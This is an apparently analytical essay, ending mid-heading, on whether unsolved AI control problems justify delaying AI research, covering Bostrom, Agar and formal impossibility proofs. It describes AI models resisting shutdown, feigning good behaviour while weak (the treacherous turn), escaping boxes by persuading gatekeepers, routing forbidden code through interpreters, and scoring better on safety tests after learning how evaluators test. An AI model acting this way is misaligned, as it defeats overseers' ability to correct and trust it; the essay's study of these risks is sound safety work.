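# Does the risk of an unfriendly superintelligence justify delaying AI research? How to judge whether an unsolved safety problem will be solved

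## The argument for delay and the reply that the problem will be solved

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many general fields. Nobody has built one. Philosophers and AI researchers have argued for years over whether people could control one, and whether they should slow AI research until they know how. The best-known text in that debate is *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Bostrom called the problem of how to control a superintelligence the "control problem." He argued that nobody has solved it, and that building a superintelligence before solving it could cause human extinction.

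Many readers took this as a call to delay AI research. One of them was the philosopher Nicholas Agar. In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016), he granted that the control problem is unsolved but denied that this is a reason to slow down. He argued that people can reasonably expect to solve some of the problems they have not yet solved, that the control problem is one of these, and that holding back the research would only delay the solution.

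In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying the development of superintelligence until 2040, in part by slowing research, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A government or a company can slow research, the training of new systems, or their deployment, and a good argument for slowing one may be a poor argument for slowing another. Agar argues against delaying research.

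### Bostrom's argument, step by step

Bostrom starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any intellectual task a human can. He thinks AGI is possible, but in 2014 he was cautious about when it would arrive. In *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, Brundage quotes him as giving human-level machine intelligence a "fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by mid-century, while allowing that it might come much sooner or much later.

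The next step in the argument is the intelligence explosion. The human engineers who built the AGI can presumably improve it, so an AGI that matches them at intellectual work can improve itself, and each improvement makes it better at making the next one. Bostrom expects this loop to take a system from modest abilities to radical superintelligence in a short time.

Bostrom models the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the effort put into improving it divided by its recalcitrance, his term for the difficulty of improving it. In symbols, d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*, where *I* is intelligence, *O* is effort and *R* is recalcitrance. While humans do all the work, *O* stays roughly constant and intelligence grows linearly. Once the system does some of the research, *O* includes a part that grows with *I*, say *O* = *H* + *cI*, where *H* is the human contribution. When *cI* overtakes *H*, which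 Bostrom calls the crossover, the system becomes the main source of its own improvement. If *R* stays fixed, growth from then on is close to exponential. But if every gain makes the next one proportionally harder, *R* grows along with *I*, the two cancel, and growth is linear again.

A good deal therefore depends on *R*, and Brundage reports some well-placed doubters. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suspects that growing complexity may become a barrier for machines, as for people. The economist Robin Hanson replies that "intelligence" is a name for being good at many separate mental tasks, so there is no single place to improve it and no plausible way for one project to get far ahead of all the others. Katja Grace, a researcher who worked through the book in detail, found surprisingly little evidence that funding for a technology, which she used as a proxy for effort, has much to do with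 how fast it advances. Bostrom concedes that the takeoff might be slow. He worries most about a fast one, lasting minutes, hours or days, because people would have no time to deliberate and would have to rely on whatever they had prepared.

None of this is yet a reason for alarm, because a very intelligent machine might also be very kind. Bostrom argues that we can't count on this. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. On this view, intelligence is skill at reaching goals, and it doesn't determine what those goals are. Brundage gives the example of a person as clever as Einstein whose ultimate aim is to count the blades of grass in a yard. Such a person would seem odd, but the description isn't contradictory.

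A second thesis, which Bostrom calls instrumental convergence, explains why odd goals can be dangerous. Certain things will help a system achieve its goals, whatever they are: staying in existence, keeping its present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving its technology and acquiring resources. Even a system that only aims to count blades of grass has a use for more computers, energy and land, and a motive to stop anyone who might switch it off. "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources," Bostrom writes. Here, an unfriendly superintelligence means one whose goals conflict with human survival or interests, whether or not it bears us any malice.

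The obvious remedy is to give the machine good goals. Getting an AI system to have the goals its makers intend is the part of the control problem now called alignment. Bostrom thinks it is hard because of what he calls perverse instantiation, where a system satisfies the goal as stated but in a way its makers would hate. A machine told to make us smile may paralyse our facial muscles into permanent grins. *Superintelligence*, a review essay by Goertzel (2015) that shares its short title with Bostrom's book, reproduces the next step in the example. If the makers forbid the machine to interfere with the face, it produces the same grins by stimulating the part of the motor cortex that controls the face. The goal "make us happy" has the same problem, since the machine could achieve it with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres. The pattern is more troubling than any one example, because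 each repair closes only the loophole that somebody thought of.

Bostrom considers containing the machine in a "box", cut off from the internet and from any means of moving things about. He answers that it might generate radio waves by shuffling electrons in its own circuits, or talk a human gatekeeper into letting it out. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a step-by-step reconstruction from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, concludes that containment is unreliable against a system that can find ways out that we do not. That leaves choosing the system's motives as the only method with a chance of working.

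The last step in the argument is that there may be no second try. An unfriendly superintelligence would prevent its makers from replacing it or changing its preferences, and Bostrom writes in the preface that it looks as though "we will only get one chance". He also doesn't think that good behaviour in the early stages would show that a system is safe, because a system with bad goals has reason to cooperate while it is weak and to strike only once it is strong enough to win, which he calls the treacherous turn.

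Together, these steps lead Bostrom to call existential catastrophe "a plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion. The wording is guarded, since "plausible" is weaker than "probable" and "default" means what happens if nobody takes special care. Goertzel, who builds AGI systems and disagrees with much of the book, complains that Bostrom never states that ordinary AI engineering would probably kill everyone, but keeps suggesting it through his choice of topics and phrasing.

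### What Bostrom says about speed

Agar writes that Bostrom "urges that we delay" human-level AI until somebody solves the control problem. Goertzel also takes Bostrom to conclude that we should slow AGI down. Bostrom's position in chapter 14 of the book, where he discusses strategy for science and technology, is more complicated.

The central idea is the principle of differential technological development, which holds that society should slow the development of dangerous technologies, especially those that raise the risk of human extinction, and speed up the development of beneficial ones, especially those that protect against dangers from nature or from other technologies. The principle concerns relative speed, so it is satisfied if work on controlling AI gets far enough ahead of work on making AI powerful, whether because the work on control sped up or because the work on power slowed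 down.

The idea is older than the book. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces the term to a paper Bostrom published in 2002. According to the EA Forum's *Differential progress*, he first offered it as an alternative to the view that technological progress as a whole should slow down. In the same paper, he counted superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting. In a passage quoted in *Differential technological development*, a compilation of his and other writings, he argued that we must face the dangers of superintelligence at some point "no matter what", and that getting it early would help with other risks, such as those from nanotechnology.

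By 2014 Bostrom's emphasis had shifted. The same compilation quotes his answer in chapter 14 to the objection that slowing research is futile because somebody will eventually build any feasible technology. He is willing to assume what he calls the technological completion conjecture, which holds that people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide unless scientific effort more or less stops. But he argues that when a technology arrives, who develops it and what else exists by then can still matter a great deal, and that funding can influence all three. He adds that scientists almost never raise the futility objection when a government proposes to increase their budgets.

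In chapter 14, Bostrom leans towards AI arriving later. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of the chapter, faster computer hardware would bring machine intelligence sooner, which is "probably bad". It would let developers succeed by brute force, with less understanding of what they had made. It would also leave unused computing power for a new AI to expand into, which would make an intelligence explosion faster, and it would let small projects that may care less about safety compete. On balance, Bostrom considers faster hardware bad from what he calls the impersonal view, which gives weight to the interests of all possible future people as well as those now living.

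The person-affecting view, which counts only people now alive, weighs against delay. Those people will die within a century or so unless something changes, and advanced technology might save them. Bostrom acknowledged this in 2014. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom notes with some surprise that Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view throughout his analysis in a 2026 paper.

The Karlsruhe reconstruction sets out another, more practical argument against waiting. Society will prepare seriously for superintelligence only once a large research effort is under way. An effort that begins early has weaker supporting technology and so takes longer to succeed. Starting sooner would therefore give society more time to prepare. Anyone who wants to delay research has to answer this argument, and the answer will depend on whether people actually use that time to prepare.

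A famous passage near the end of the book seems to favour Agar's reading. Bostrom compares humanity to small children playing with a bomb, and says the sensible thing would be to "put it down gently", leave the room and find an adult. Agar quotes the comparison but leaves out this advice, which Chace includes in *Book review superintelligence*. The advice does sound like a plea to stop, but Bostrom goes on to say that there are many children, each with their own trigger, and that they are most unlikely all to put it down. It would be strange to base a policy on a step that Bostrom himself thinks so unlikely. Brundage hardly disputes the principle of differential development, but he finds little concrete policy in these chapters and says the book offers little insight into which technologies to slow down or speed up, or how.

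So it is fair to say that Bostrom urges delay, since he wanted the control problem solved before superintelligence arrived and thought a later arrival would probably help. But the other half of his position is that work on control should be sped up, and nothing in Agar's paper counts against that.

### Agar's reply

Agar does not set out his argument in numbered form, but it goes naturally into six premises and a conclusion.

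1. We currently have no solution to the control problem.
2. For some unsolved technological problems we have a rational expectation of a solution, meaning good grounds, short of a guarantee, to proceed as if somebody will solve them. For others we have no such grounds.
3. The control problem belongs with those we can expect to solve, because existing trends in AI indicate how the solution will come about.
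4. The solution will come from progress in AI itself, so delaying AI research delays the solution.
5. The risk of an unfriendly superintelligence that remains is very small, though not zero.
6. The expected benefits of AI are large enough to justify a very small risk, much as the benefits of exercise justify the slight risk of a heart attack on a morning jog.

*Conclusion:* Fear of an unfriendly superintelligence is not a good reason to delay AI research.

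Bostrom would accept the first premise and does not obviously disagree with the second. The argument depends mostly on the third, which Agar supports by predicting that the first AI systems able to act on their own will be what he calls clumsy agents, poor at forming plans about the world and carrying them out. He therefore expects programmers to see bad goals in action and correct them long before the systems become dangerous.

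The third and fourth premises are easy to confuse, but either could be true without the other. Suppose we can expect a solution, but it will come from mathematicians and philosophers who don't need better AI systems. Then the third premise is true, the fourth is false, and delay might be an excellent idea because it gives those people more time. Now suppose that only progress in AI could produce a solution, but we have no good grounds to expect one. Delay would then not help us find one, but the case for giving up on superintelligence altogether would be rather strong.

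Agar raises something like that second possibility against Bostrom. He says that if the control problem is a contest of wits against a vastly superior opponent, we should expect to lose whenever we play. A pause would then only postpone the defeat, and the only effective response would be to abandon AI completely. This is a good objection to relying on boxes and gatekeepers. It is much weaker against Bostrom's preferred method, which is to settle the machine's motives before it is powerful. At that stage we face a hard design problem rather than a superintelligent opponent, and more time can help us solve it.

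Bostrom and Agar disagree about where progress on that design problem comes from. Goertzel quotes Bostrom's remark in chapter 14 that the role for "trial and error and accumulation of experimental results" seems quite limited in solving the control problem. Bostrom expects progress to depend on exceptional feats of thought. Agar thinks it is very difficult to work out from scratch how to make a superintelligence be nice to people, and much easier to get there by building modest systems and fixing what goes wrong. The degree to which progress on safety depends on progress in AI capabilities is the *coupling* between the two. Bostrom's principle can work if the coupling is weak, because researchers can then hold back capabilities while continuing to work on safety. If the coupling is strong, holding back capabilities also holds back safety, and Agar's fourth premise is close to the truth.

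The fifth premise does not follow from the ones before it, and readers who agree with Agar worry about this less than they should. We can have good grounds to expect a solution without knowing that failure is very improbable. A person may reasonably expect to recover from an operation that kills one patient in twenty. But if failure means human extinction, one in twenty is an enormous risk, and the comparison with jogging no longer helps.

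### Statements A and B

Agar's sharpest criticism is that Bostrom confuses two claims. Statement A is that progress in AI is likely to produce a superintelligence that forms the goal of driving humanity extinct, and that we could then do little to stop it. Statement B is only that if a superintelligence forms that goal, we could do little to stop it. A gives us reason to delay AI research, but B doesn't until we learn how likely it is that a superintelligence will form that goal.

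Suppose, for illustration, that a hostile superintelligence would have a 95 per cent chance of causing human extinction. If the chance that one arises is one in two, the risk of extinction by this route is about 48 per cent. If the chance is one in a thousand, the risk is a little under 0.1 per cent, even though Statement B is equally true in both cases.

According to Agar, Bostrom's thought experiments support B but not A. Agar is clearly right about the boxing examples. In these, Bostrom imagines being a machine that wants to escape and asks how it might use radio waves or persuade its gatekeeper. The examples show that a hostile superintelligence would be hard to contain. They cannot show that anyone is likely to build one, because Bostrom starts by assuming that the machine is hostile.

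The phrase "form the goal to send humanity extinct" is misleading, because Bostrom's argument doesn't require a machine with that goal. The machine that paralyses our faces is trying to make us smile, as we asked, and need not kill anyone. The grass-counter's goal is to count grass. Agar recognises this earlier in the paper, where he quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on these dangers, to the effect that an AI need neither love nor hate us to have other uses for our atoms. He also mentions that extinction might be a means to some further goal. But he then describes the threat as an intention to destroy us, which makes it sound more exotic than it is.

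A fairer version of statement A would say that progress in AI is likely to yield a superintelligence whose goals conflict with human survival or interests, and that we could then do little about it. Some of Bostrom's thought experiments are relevant to this version. Perverse instantiation explains how well-meant instructions go wrong, and instrumental convergence explains how harmless-sounding goals come to compete with ours. Both concern how a dangerous goal might arise, which Agar says the thought experiments leave out.

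Bostrom's arguments support delay less than his admirers tend to suppose. The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible in principle, and no probability follows from it. Goertzel notes that the laws of thermodynamics also allow in principle that your head might reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken, which nobody worries about. He also observes that engineers do not pick minds at random from the space of possible minds. They build particular systems, teach them and use them, and later systems develop from those. Instrumental convergence is more informative about what to expect, but Bostrom puts it in terms of a "wide range" of goals and a "broad spectrum" of agents, and as Goertzel says, nobody knows whether that means 90 per cent of them or 1 per cent. The examples of perverse instantiation assume a machine that takes a short verbal instruction completely literally.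 Goertzel thinks that they count against certain simple designs, but that a system which absorbed human values through long dealings with people might not behave this way.

Agar's objection therefore still stands in a weaker form. Bostrom shows that indifferent goals would be dangerous and gives some reason to think they could easily arise, but he does not show that they are likely to. A case for caution does not require him to show that, however. Goertzel reads Bostrom as holding that even a 1 per cent chance of human-level AGI in the near future would pose a risk that deserves careful attention, which is understandable when extinction is at stake. Agar offers a choice between A, which would justify delay, and B, which would not. An intermediate claim is that an unfriendly superintelligence is an appreciable possibility, say one chance in ten or one in fifty. That claim might also justify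 delay, depending on what delay would achieve and what we would lose by it.

### What would decide between them

A reader choosing between Bostrom and Agar therefore has to find out several things that neither man could establish in 2014 or 2016. The reader must first know what would count as a solution to the control problem and whether one is possible. It would also help to know how people have fared when they went ahead expecting to solve other problems, partly to guard against *horizon bias*, the tendency to believe that whatever technology could conceivably do is close at hand.

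AI systems themselves also provide evidence, and far more of it now than Agar or Bostrom had. Agar predicts that bad goals will become visible early, in systems too clumsy to do much harm, and that programmers will be able to remove them. Bostrom's treacherous turn is the opposite possibility, that a system with bad goals behaves well while it is weak. Evidence that faults in early systems are visible and easy to fix would strongly support Agar's third premise, while evidence that systems learn to hide their faults would remove nearly all its support, because his method depends on noticing what needs correction.

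Even a solution that is certain to come may come too late. Whether it comes in time depends on how soon somebody builds a superintelligence and on the *rate of safety progress*, the share of the remaining risk of catastrophe that a year of safety work removes. Delaying research or training changes when superintelligence arrives. Whether it also changes the rate of safety progress depends on the coupling, so a person who has no view about the coupling cannot yet say whether a year's delay would make us safer.

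## Stating the problem and checking that a solution is possible

Agar thinks we can expect somebody to solve the control problem. He would be wrong if the problem had no solution, and several authors claim to have shown that it has none, some with mathematical proofs. Their claim is also awkward for Bostrom, who wants a solution before superintelligence arrives. If they are right, delaying AI research until somebody solves the problem means delaying it for ever.

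Whether they are right depends on what we want a solution to do. Bostrom's problem is how to control what a superintelligence would do, and that description fits at least three different problems.

### Three versions of the control problem

The most ambitious version of the problem is to find a *universal test*, a single method that can take any program and correctly determine, in finite time, whether it will ever do harm.

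A more modest version asks for *assurance about one system*. Engineers build a particular system in a way that lets them check it, and they give good grounds for thinking that it will keep to acceptable behaviour under conditions they have stated. (Engineers call a document that sets out such grounds a safety case, and it could also serve as the condition for resuming training after a pause.)

The least demanding version asks only for *tolerable risk*, a chance of catastrophe below some level that people have agreed to accept.

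Solving one version of the problem need not solve the others. A universal test might correctly classify every superintelligence anyone knows how to build as dangerous, which would be useful but would not give us a safe one. Engineers might have excellent assurance that their own system is safe without having any about a rival's. The risk might also become tolerable without anyone proving that a system is safe. For example, three safeguards that each miss one attack in a hundred would together miss one in a million if they failed independently. That condition matters a good deal, because a clever opponent would look for an attack that beats all three.

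Agar's argument requires only that the risk be tolerable, because his fifth premise accepts that a very small risk will remain. Bostrom fears that we will get only one chance, so his argument requires something closer to assurance that the first superintelligence will be safe. If a dozen laboratories each build one, every system will need its own assurance, but a dozen systems are still far fewer than all possible programs, so neither argument requires a test that works on every program.

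### The halting argument

The best-known impossibility proof is about the universal test. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) gives this proof by adapting a result that Alan Turing published in the 1930s.

The halting problem is to find a method that takes any program and any input and determines whether the program will eventually halt or run for ever. Turing proved that no such method exists. Suppose somebody has written a program D that always gives the right answer. We can then write another program, G, that takes the code of any program and uses D to find out whether that program halts when it receives its own code as input. G then runs for ever if D's answer is "halts", and halts if D's answer is "never halts". When G receives its own code, D's answer is about G itself, and G does the opposite. D is therefore wrong about G, which contradicts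 the assumption that D is always right.

Alfonseca and colleagues use this to prove that there is no universal test for harm. For any program T and input I, they construct a program called HaltHarm that runs T on I and then harms humans. T only computes and does no harm by itself, so HaltHarm harms people only if T halts. Applying a universal test for harm to HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T halts. Since this works for every T and every I, such a test would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

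*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a small example of what such a test would have to achieve. A program checks whether 4, 6, 8 and so on are each the sum of two primes. If it finds a number that is not, it opens a safe that it must never open. The program is short and any programmer could read it, but to certify that it will never open the safe, we would have to prove Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and nobody has found an exception below 4 × 10¹⁸.

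Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that "the containment problem is incomputable." (Confusingly, they use "control problem" to mean a procedure that runs a program if and only if the program is harmless, which is much narrower than Bostrom's problem.) Their preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), argued that containment is impossible in principle. By 2021 their wording was more careful: they wrote of "total containment" and added a passage on approximate solutions. Programmers make progress on other incomputable problems, such as checking source code, by tolerating some mistakes. Alfonseca and colleagues now say that, at best, we would have to live with an error rate that is arbitrarily small but never zero. This is a large concession, because the risk would be tolerable if the error rate were small enough.

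The result is closely related to a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It shows that no general method can decide whether a program has a given property, if the property concerns what programs compute and some programs have it while others don't. Alfonseca and colleagues infer that we may not be able to tell when a superintelligence has arrived. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) objects to this use of Rice's theorem. He develops a formalism for traits of machines, such as being contained or moral, and concludes that the theorem cannot in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has them. He may be right, but the HaltHarm construction does not rely on Rice's theorem. It seems best to accept that a universal test is impossible and ask what follows.

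### From all programs to one program

The fact that no method can predict every program implies very little about any particular program. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge made this point in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops, for example, is predictable. Likewise, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that engineers build reliable calculators even though no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will always behave like a calculator.

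Formal verification proves that a particular program does what it should. Engineers specify precisely what the software should do, then construct a proof, which a computer can check, that the code does it. CSER mentions that researchers have done this for an operating system. Programmers can also write code in a style that makes such a proof easier to find. So, at least for software of this kind, people can have assurance about one system without a test that works for every system.

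The comparison does not entirely favour optimists. A proof of this kind covers only what the engineers wrote in the specification, and it assumes that the hardware works properly. People know how to write a specification for an operating system, but nobody has written one for "does not harm people", and Fox doubts that we can easily make our wishes precise enough for a machine to interpret faithfully. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that very few programs behave as intended in all circumstances, as the difficulty of computer security shows.

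Alfonseca and colleagues reject verification as a solution because, they say, it works only for highly restricted classes of programs, such as those used in train scheduling. They argue that a superintelligence meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change will need powerful sensors, the state of the world as its input and a language in which one can write any program. They therefore assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, and that at least one of its possible actions harms people. On these assumptions, they think, nobody could work out whether the superintelligence will do harm.

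This is the weakest step in the paper, because a machine that can run HaltHarm might never run it. According to CSER, engineers could build a system that does not execute arbitrary subroutines, and the problems we want it to solve are not arbitrary. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's observation that a person with pencil, paper and enough discipline can carry out any program, but that hardly makes people unpredictable in principle, since they have reasons for the calculations they choose to do.

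Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept this reply but think it leaves engineers with a job that nobody yet knows how to do. A language model with external memory can already simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The builders of a superintelligence would have to show that it lacks this ability, or at least that its harmful behaviour doesn't depend on what arbitrary programs do. CSER concedes that complex programs can have consequences their makers did not intend, and regards this as a great potential source of risk.

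### What the newer theorems rule out

Since 2024, several authors have applied these ideas to systems closer to those people use. Their papers' titles tend to sound conclusive, so it helps to check what each paper assumes.

Today's AI agents consist of a language model in a loop with a computer that runs the code the model requests. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, assume such a loop with no limit on running time, and they count a program as dangerous if it computes the same thing as some known dangerous program. Their simplest agent runs a harmless tool and then, if the tool ever finishes, runs a dangerous program. To predict whether this agent will do harm, we would have to predict whether the tool will halt. No algorithm can do that for every tool, so no algorithm can sort all agents into safe and unsafe. No filter can block every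 dangerous program while letting every other program through, either. An approved list of tools doesn't help if it includes an interpreter (a program that runs other programs), because the agent can give the interpreter the forbidden program as data. This matters in practice because developers commonly give agents an interpreter.

Franco and Gershenson also prove that every certification method misses some safe agent, even one that makes the same harmless request at every step. This is less serious than it sounds, because they build the missed agent specifically to defeat the method, and a developer who wants to certify one agent doesn't need a method that covers all the others. They acknowledge that the safety of a single agent is a single proposition, which somebody could in principle prove. Their proof that agents that are provably safe on their own can behave unsafely together is a bigger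 concern for anyone counting on assurance.

Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper who must decide, from the code alone, whether to run programs that an AI has written. He assumes that the programs may run forever and that every verdict must rest on evidence a machine can check in a finite time. If the rule is "never open the safe", a gatekeeper who watches for long enough will catch every violation, but no rulebook can clear every safe program. If the rule is that a program must eventually answer every request, no rulebook can identify all the programs that comply, or all those that don't. He also shows how to write a safe program that a given rulebook misses, by having the program search for a certificate of its own safety and open the safe if it finds one. A sound rulebook can never certify this program, so the program never opens the safe and is therefore safe.

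Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and concluded that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". It therefore matters little for ordinary software, where hardly anyone is trying to defeat the checker. A hostile superintelligence that submits code to a human gatekeeper is a very capable adversary, whereas engineers who choose a system's design have no wish to defeat their own proof. The theorem therefore counts against relying on boxes and gatekeepers, as Agar's remark about a contest of wits did, and much less against settling the machine's motives in advance. Even a gatekeeper can avoid the problem by refusing whatever he cannot check, provided that some checkable list contains every program he must admit and none that he must refuse. Pérez-Acle works out when such a list exists.

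In a sense, all this trouble comes from allowing infinite time, whereas real computers have finite memory and people can switch them off. With a time limit, anyone can find out whether a program opens the safe by running it in isolation for that long. But Pérez-Acle proves that any check that is always right takes about as long as this on some programs. Franco and Gershenson reach a similar conclusion about agents with limits on their memory, on the size of the values they handle and on their running time. Safety becomes decidable, but it is PSPACE-complete, which means nobody knows an efficient method for deciding it. Lifting any one of the limits makes it undecidable again.

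*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), a paper about agents that accept correction, proves a more encouraging result, that a randomised procedure can efficiently decide whether any agent stays safe over a fixed number of steps. This need not contradict Pérez-Acle, since the amount of computation he derives grows with the time limit, and a hundred steps take little computation to simulate. But checking only a few steps gives little protection against Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well only while it is weak.

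Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They propose instead to build AI systems that always halt, using parts whose properties engineers have already proved. An ordinary neural network always halts because it performs a fixed amount of computation. If its input has L bits, somebody could in principle check all 2ᴸ possible inputs, but even ten characters of plain text (80 bits) allow about 10²⁴ inputs, which is too many to check in practice. They therefore suggest a guarantee that needs far less checking, in which a second program, the judge, examines each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default. The combined system then never produces an output that the judge rejects, however capable the network is.

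The guarantee is valid but limited. It can fail when developers build an agent by running the network in a loop that may never end, so Melo and colleagues want a limit on the number of steps, after which the system must enter a final state that it cannot leave. Somebody also has to write the judge, and a judge that recognised everything we mean by harm would be most of a solution to the control problem. Melo and colleagues say that making alignment decidable does not solve it.

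A different kind of theorem concerns how long it would take us to agree with an AI about what we want. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) imagines a human and an AI who exchange messages about a task with D possible states. They stop once their estimates of some quantity, such as how well an outcome serves the human, differ by no more than ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Nayebi assumes that both are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power, want to cooperate, send messages without noise and know what information the other starts with, but they may begin with different beliefs about how likely each state is. They then need at most on the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²) messages.

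The number of messages grows in proportion to D, the number of states, because the two are not assumed to begin with the same beliefs. If they did, an earlier result by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson implies that the number of messages would not depend on D. A task that takes twenty yes-or-no facts to describe has about a million states, and one that takes fifty has more than 10¹⁵. Nayebi also proves a lower bound and concludes from it that nobody can speed the process up when the number of tasks or agents is exponentially large. With noisy messages and limited computing power, the work required grows exponentially.

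This rules out only quick agreement about everything. We might still agree slowly, or agree quickly on a short list of the things that matter most, and Nayebi looks for conditions that keep the number of states manageable. The result therefore doesn't show that we could never get an AI to agree not to exterminate us. The model also gives little reason for optimism, because it assumes that the AI is cooperative, and the systems we have most reason to fear are not.

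### Predicting a system more intelligent than us

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has made some of the broadest claims of impossibility. Yampolskiy (2019) claims to prove that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions that a smarter-than-human system will take to achieve its objectives. Chess makes this plausible, since we could predict every move of the chess program Stockfish only if we played at least as well as it does. But *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, adds that we can easily predict who will win. To control a superintelligence, we would need to know the outcome it is heading towards, and we might know that without being able to predict each action it takes.

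In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy goes further and argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI. His case is most persuasive as a combination of three claims: confinement is probably imperfect, nobody can predict what the system will do, and no general test can verify that its code is safe. Yet each claim rules out only a perfect safeguard, and even together they do not prove that failure is likely. Yampolskiy recognises part of this when he notes that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result "only for arbitrary programs". If full control means certainty, he may well be right that it is impossible, but keeping the risk tolerable may still be possible.

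Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the chess reply is too quick. They argue that before we can solve alignment, we must solve the *prediction problem*, which is to predict whether an AI system's behaviour will lead to acceptable outcomes. We can predict that a chess program will win because we know its goal, but we may not know a superintelligence's goals. If its goals are a summary of how it behaves, we have to predict its behaviour to know them. If it acquired its goals in training, they may not be the ones we intended. For example, a robot that learned to find the red square in a labyrinth may have learned a preference for red ground, and may start painting the floor if given paint. We would know the goals if programmers had hard-coded them, but the most promising systems have no hard-coded goals.

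This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a superintelligence must be predictable because it is rational. It does not show that prediction is impossible, and for that Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum offer a separate argument:

1. No intelligent system can predict the results of its own deliberation with certainty.
2. If there were an algorithm for predicting whether a sufficiently intelligent system is safe, the system could use it to predict, with certainty, the results of its deliberation that bear on safety.

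*Conclusion:* There is no such algorithm.

They base the first premise on the nature of deliberation, arguing that one can find out what the reasons favour only by weighing them. The second premise relies on the idea that the algorithm must be simpler than the system it applies to, so that the system could run it.

The first premise is plausible for most of what a system might decide, but the argument works only if the premise holds for every fact about the decision that bears on safety, and that is too strong. Melo and colleagues describe a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. If its designers pass the output through a function that forces it to lie between 0 and 1, we know in advance that the answer will be in that range, even though we don't know what it will be. A system that deliberated about cats could know this about itself too. Designers can therefore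 limit the possible outcomes of deliberation without predicting the deliberation. Nobody has a comparable limit that would keep a system from harming people, but this is an unsolved design problem, and the argument gives no reason to think it can't be solved.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also concede that the argument fails if we ask only for high probability. People often predict their own decisions with fair confidence, for example that they will not have ice cream for dinner. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that, with so much at stake, we would need a method whose errors provably stay within a known margin, and that we have none for systems of this kind. They also appeal to the good regulator theorem of 1970, which they take to show that whatever controls a system must have the same structure as it. A controller for a superintelligence would then be as complex as the superintelligence,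 and potentially as dangerous. This seems to prove too much. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without resembling the room, because it only has to track the temperature.

The part of Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument that survives concerns the burden of proof. They hold that people who want to deploy a superintelligence must show beforehand that it is safe, and that a system that turns out to be harmless by luck was never safe in the relevant sense. If nobody can meet this burden, they think safety researchers should work on preventing AGI instead of controlling it. They admit that their argument rests on intuitions that may be mistaken, and they do not want it to discourage safety research. Their demand for evidence would be just as reasonable if the control problem were soluble but still unsolved, so it is not evidence that the problem is insoluble.

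### A test for claims of impossibility

Anyone who meets a new proof that the control problem is insoluble can put four questions to it:

1. Does it rule out a universal test, assurance about one system, or tolerable risk?
2. Would the same reasoning show that nobody can build a reliable calculator?
3. Do its assumptions hold for a system that careful engineers would choose to build, or does it need unlimited time, arbitrary code or a programmer who is trying to defeat the checker?
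4. Does it exclude every acceptable error rate, or only certainty and quick answers?

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) is a good exercise in checking whether a solution is possible. Part of its case is a 2026 result by Agarwal, who shows that for systems that can run any program, no general method can decide whether a system meets a non-trivial alignment property on all possible inputs. For feed-forward neural networks, in which information flows in one direction, Agarwal shows that the problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. These findings concern a universal test for systems in general, and the first would apply equally to calculators. Engineers who want assurance can choose a network that is easier to check than the worst case. The findings also concern exact answers over every input, so an acceptable error rate remains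 possible. The paper itself grants that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions.

The same paper reports that models refused harmful prompts more often on safety tests after training on texts that describe how evaluators test them. This suggests that good results on a safety test may overstate how safe a system is, which makes it harder to establish that the risk is tolerable. However, the finding is about particular models and does not prove that the safety problem is impossible to solve.

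None of the arguments above rules out assurance about one system or tolerable risk, so both are *solvable in principle*, meaning only that no known proof rules them out. Whether anyone will solve them in time remains open. The verified operating system and the network with a judge show that people can prove things about particular programs when they can say precisely what they want. Nobody has yet shown that people can do this for a useful superintelligence.

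## Deciding whether there are grounds to expect a solution

A problem may be solvable in principle even if nobody should count on solving it. Agar thinks we can count on solving the control problem, and other writers have proposed criteria we can use to check his conclusion.

### Agar's two classes

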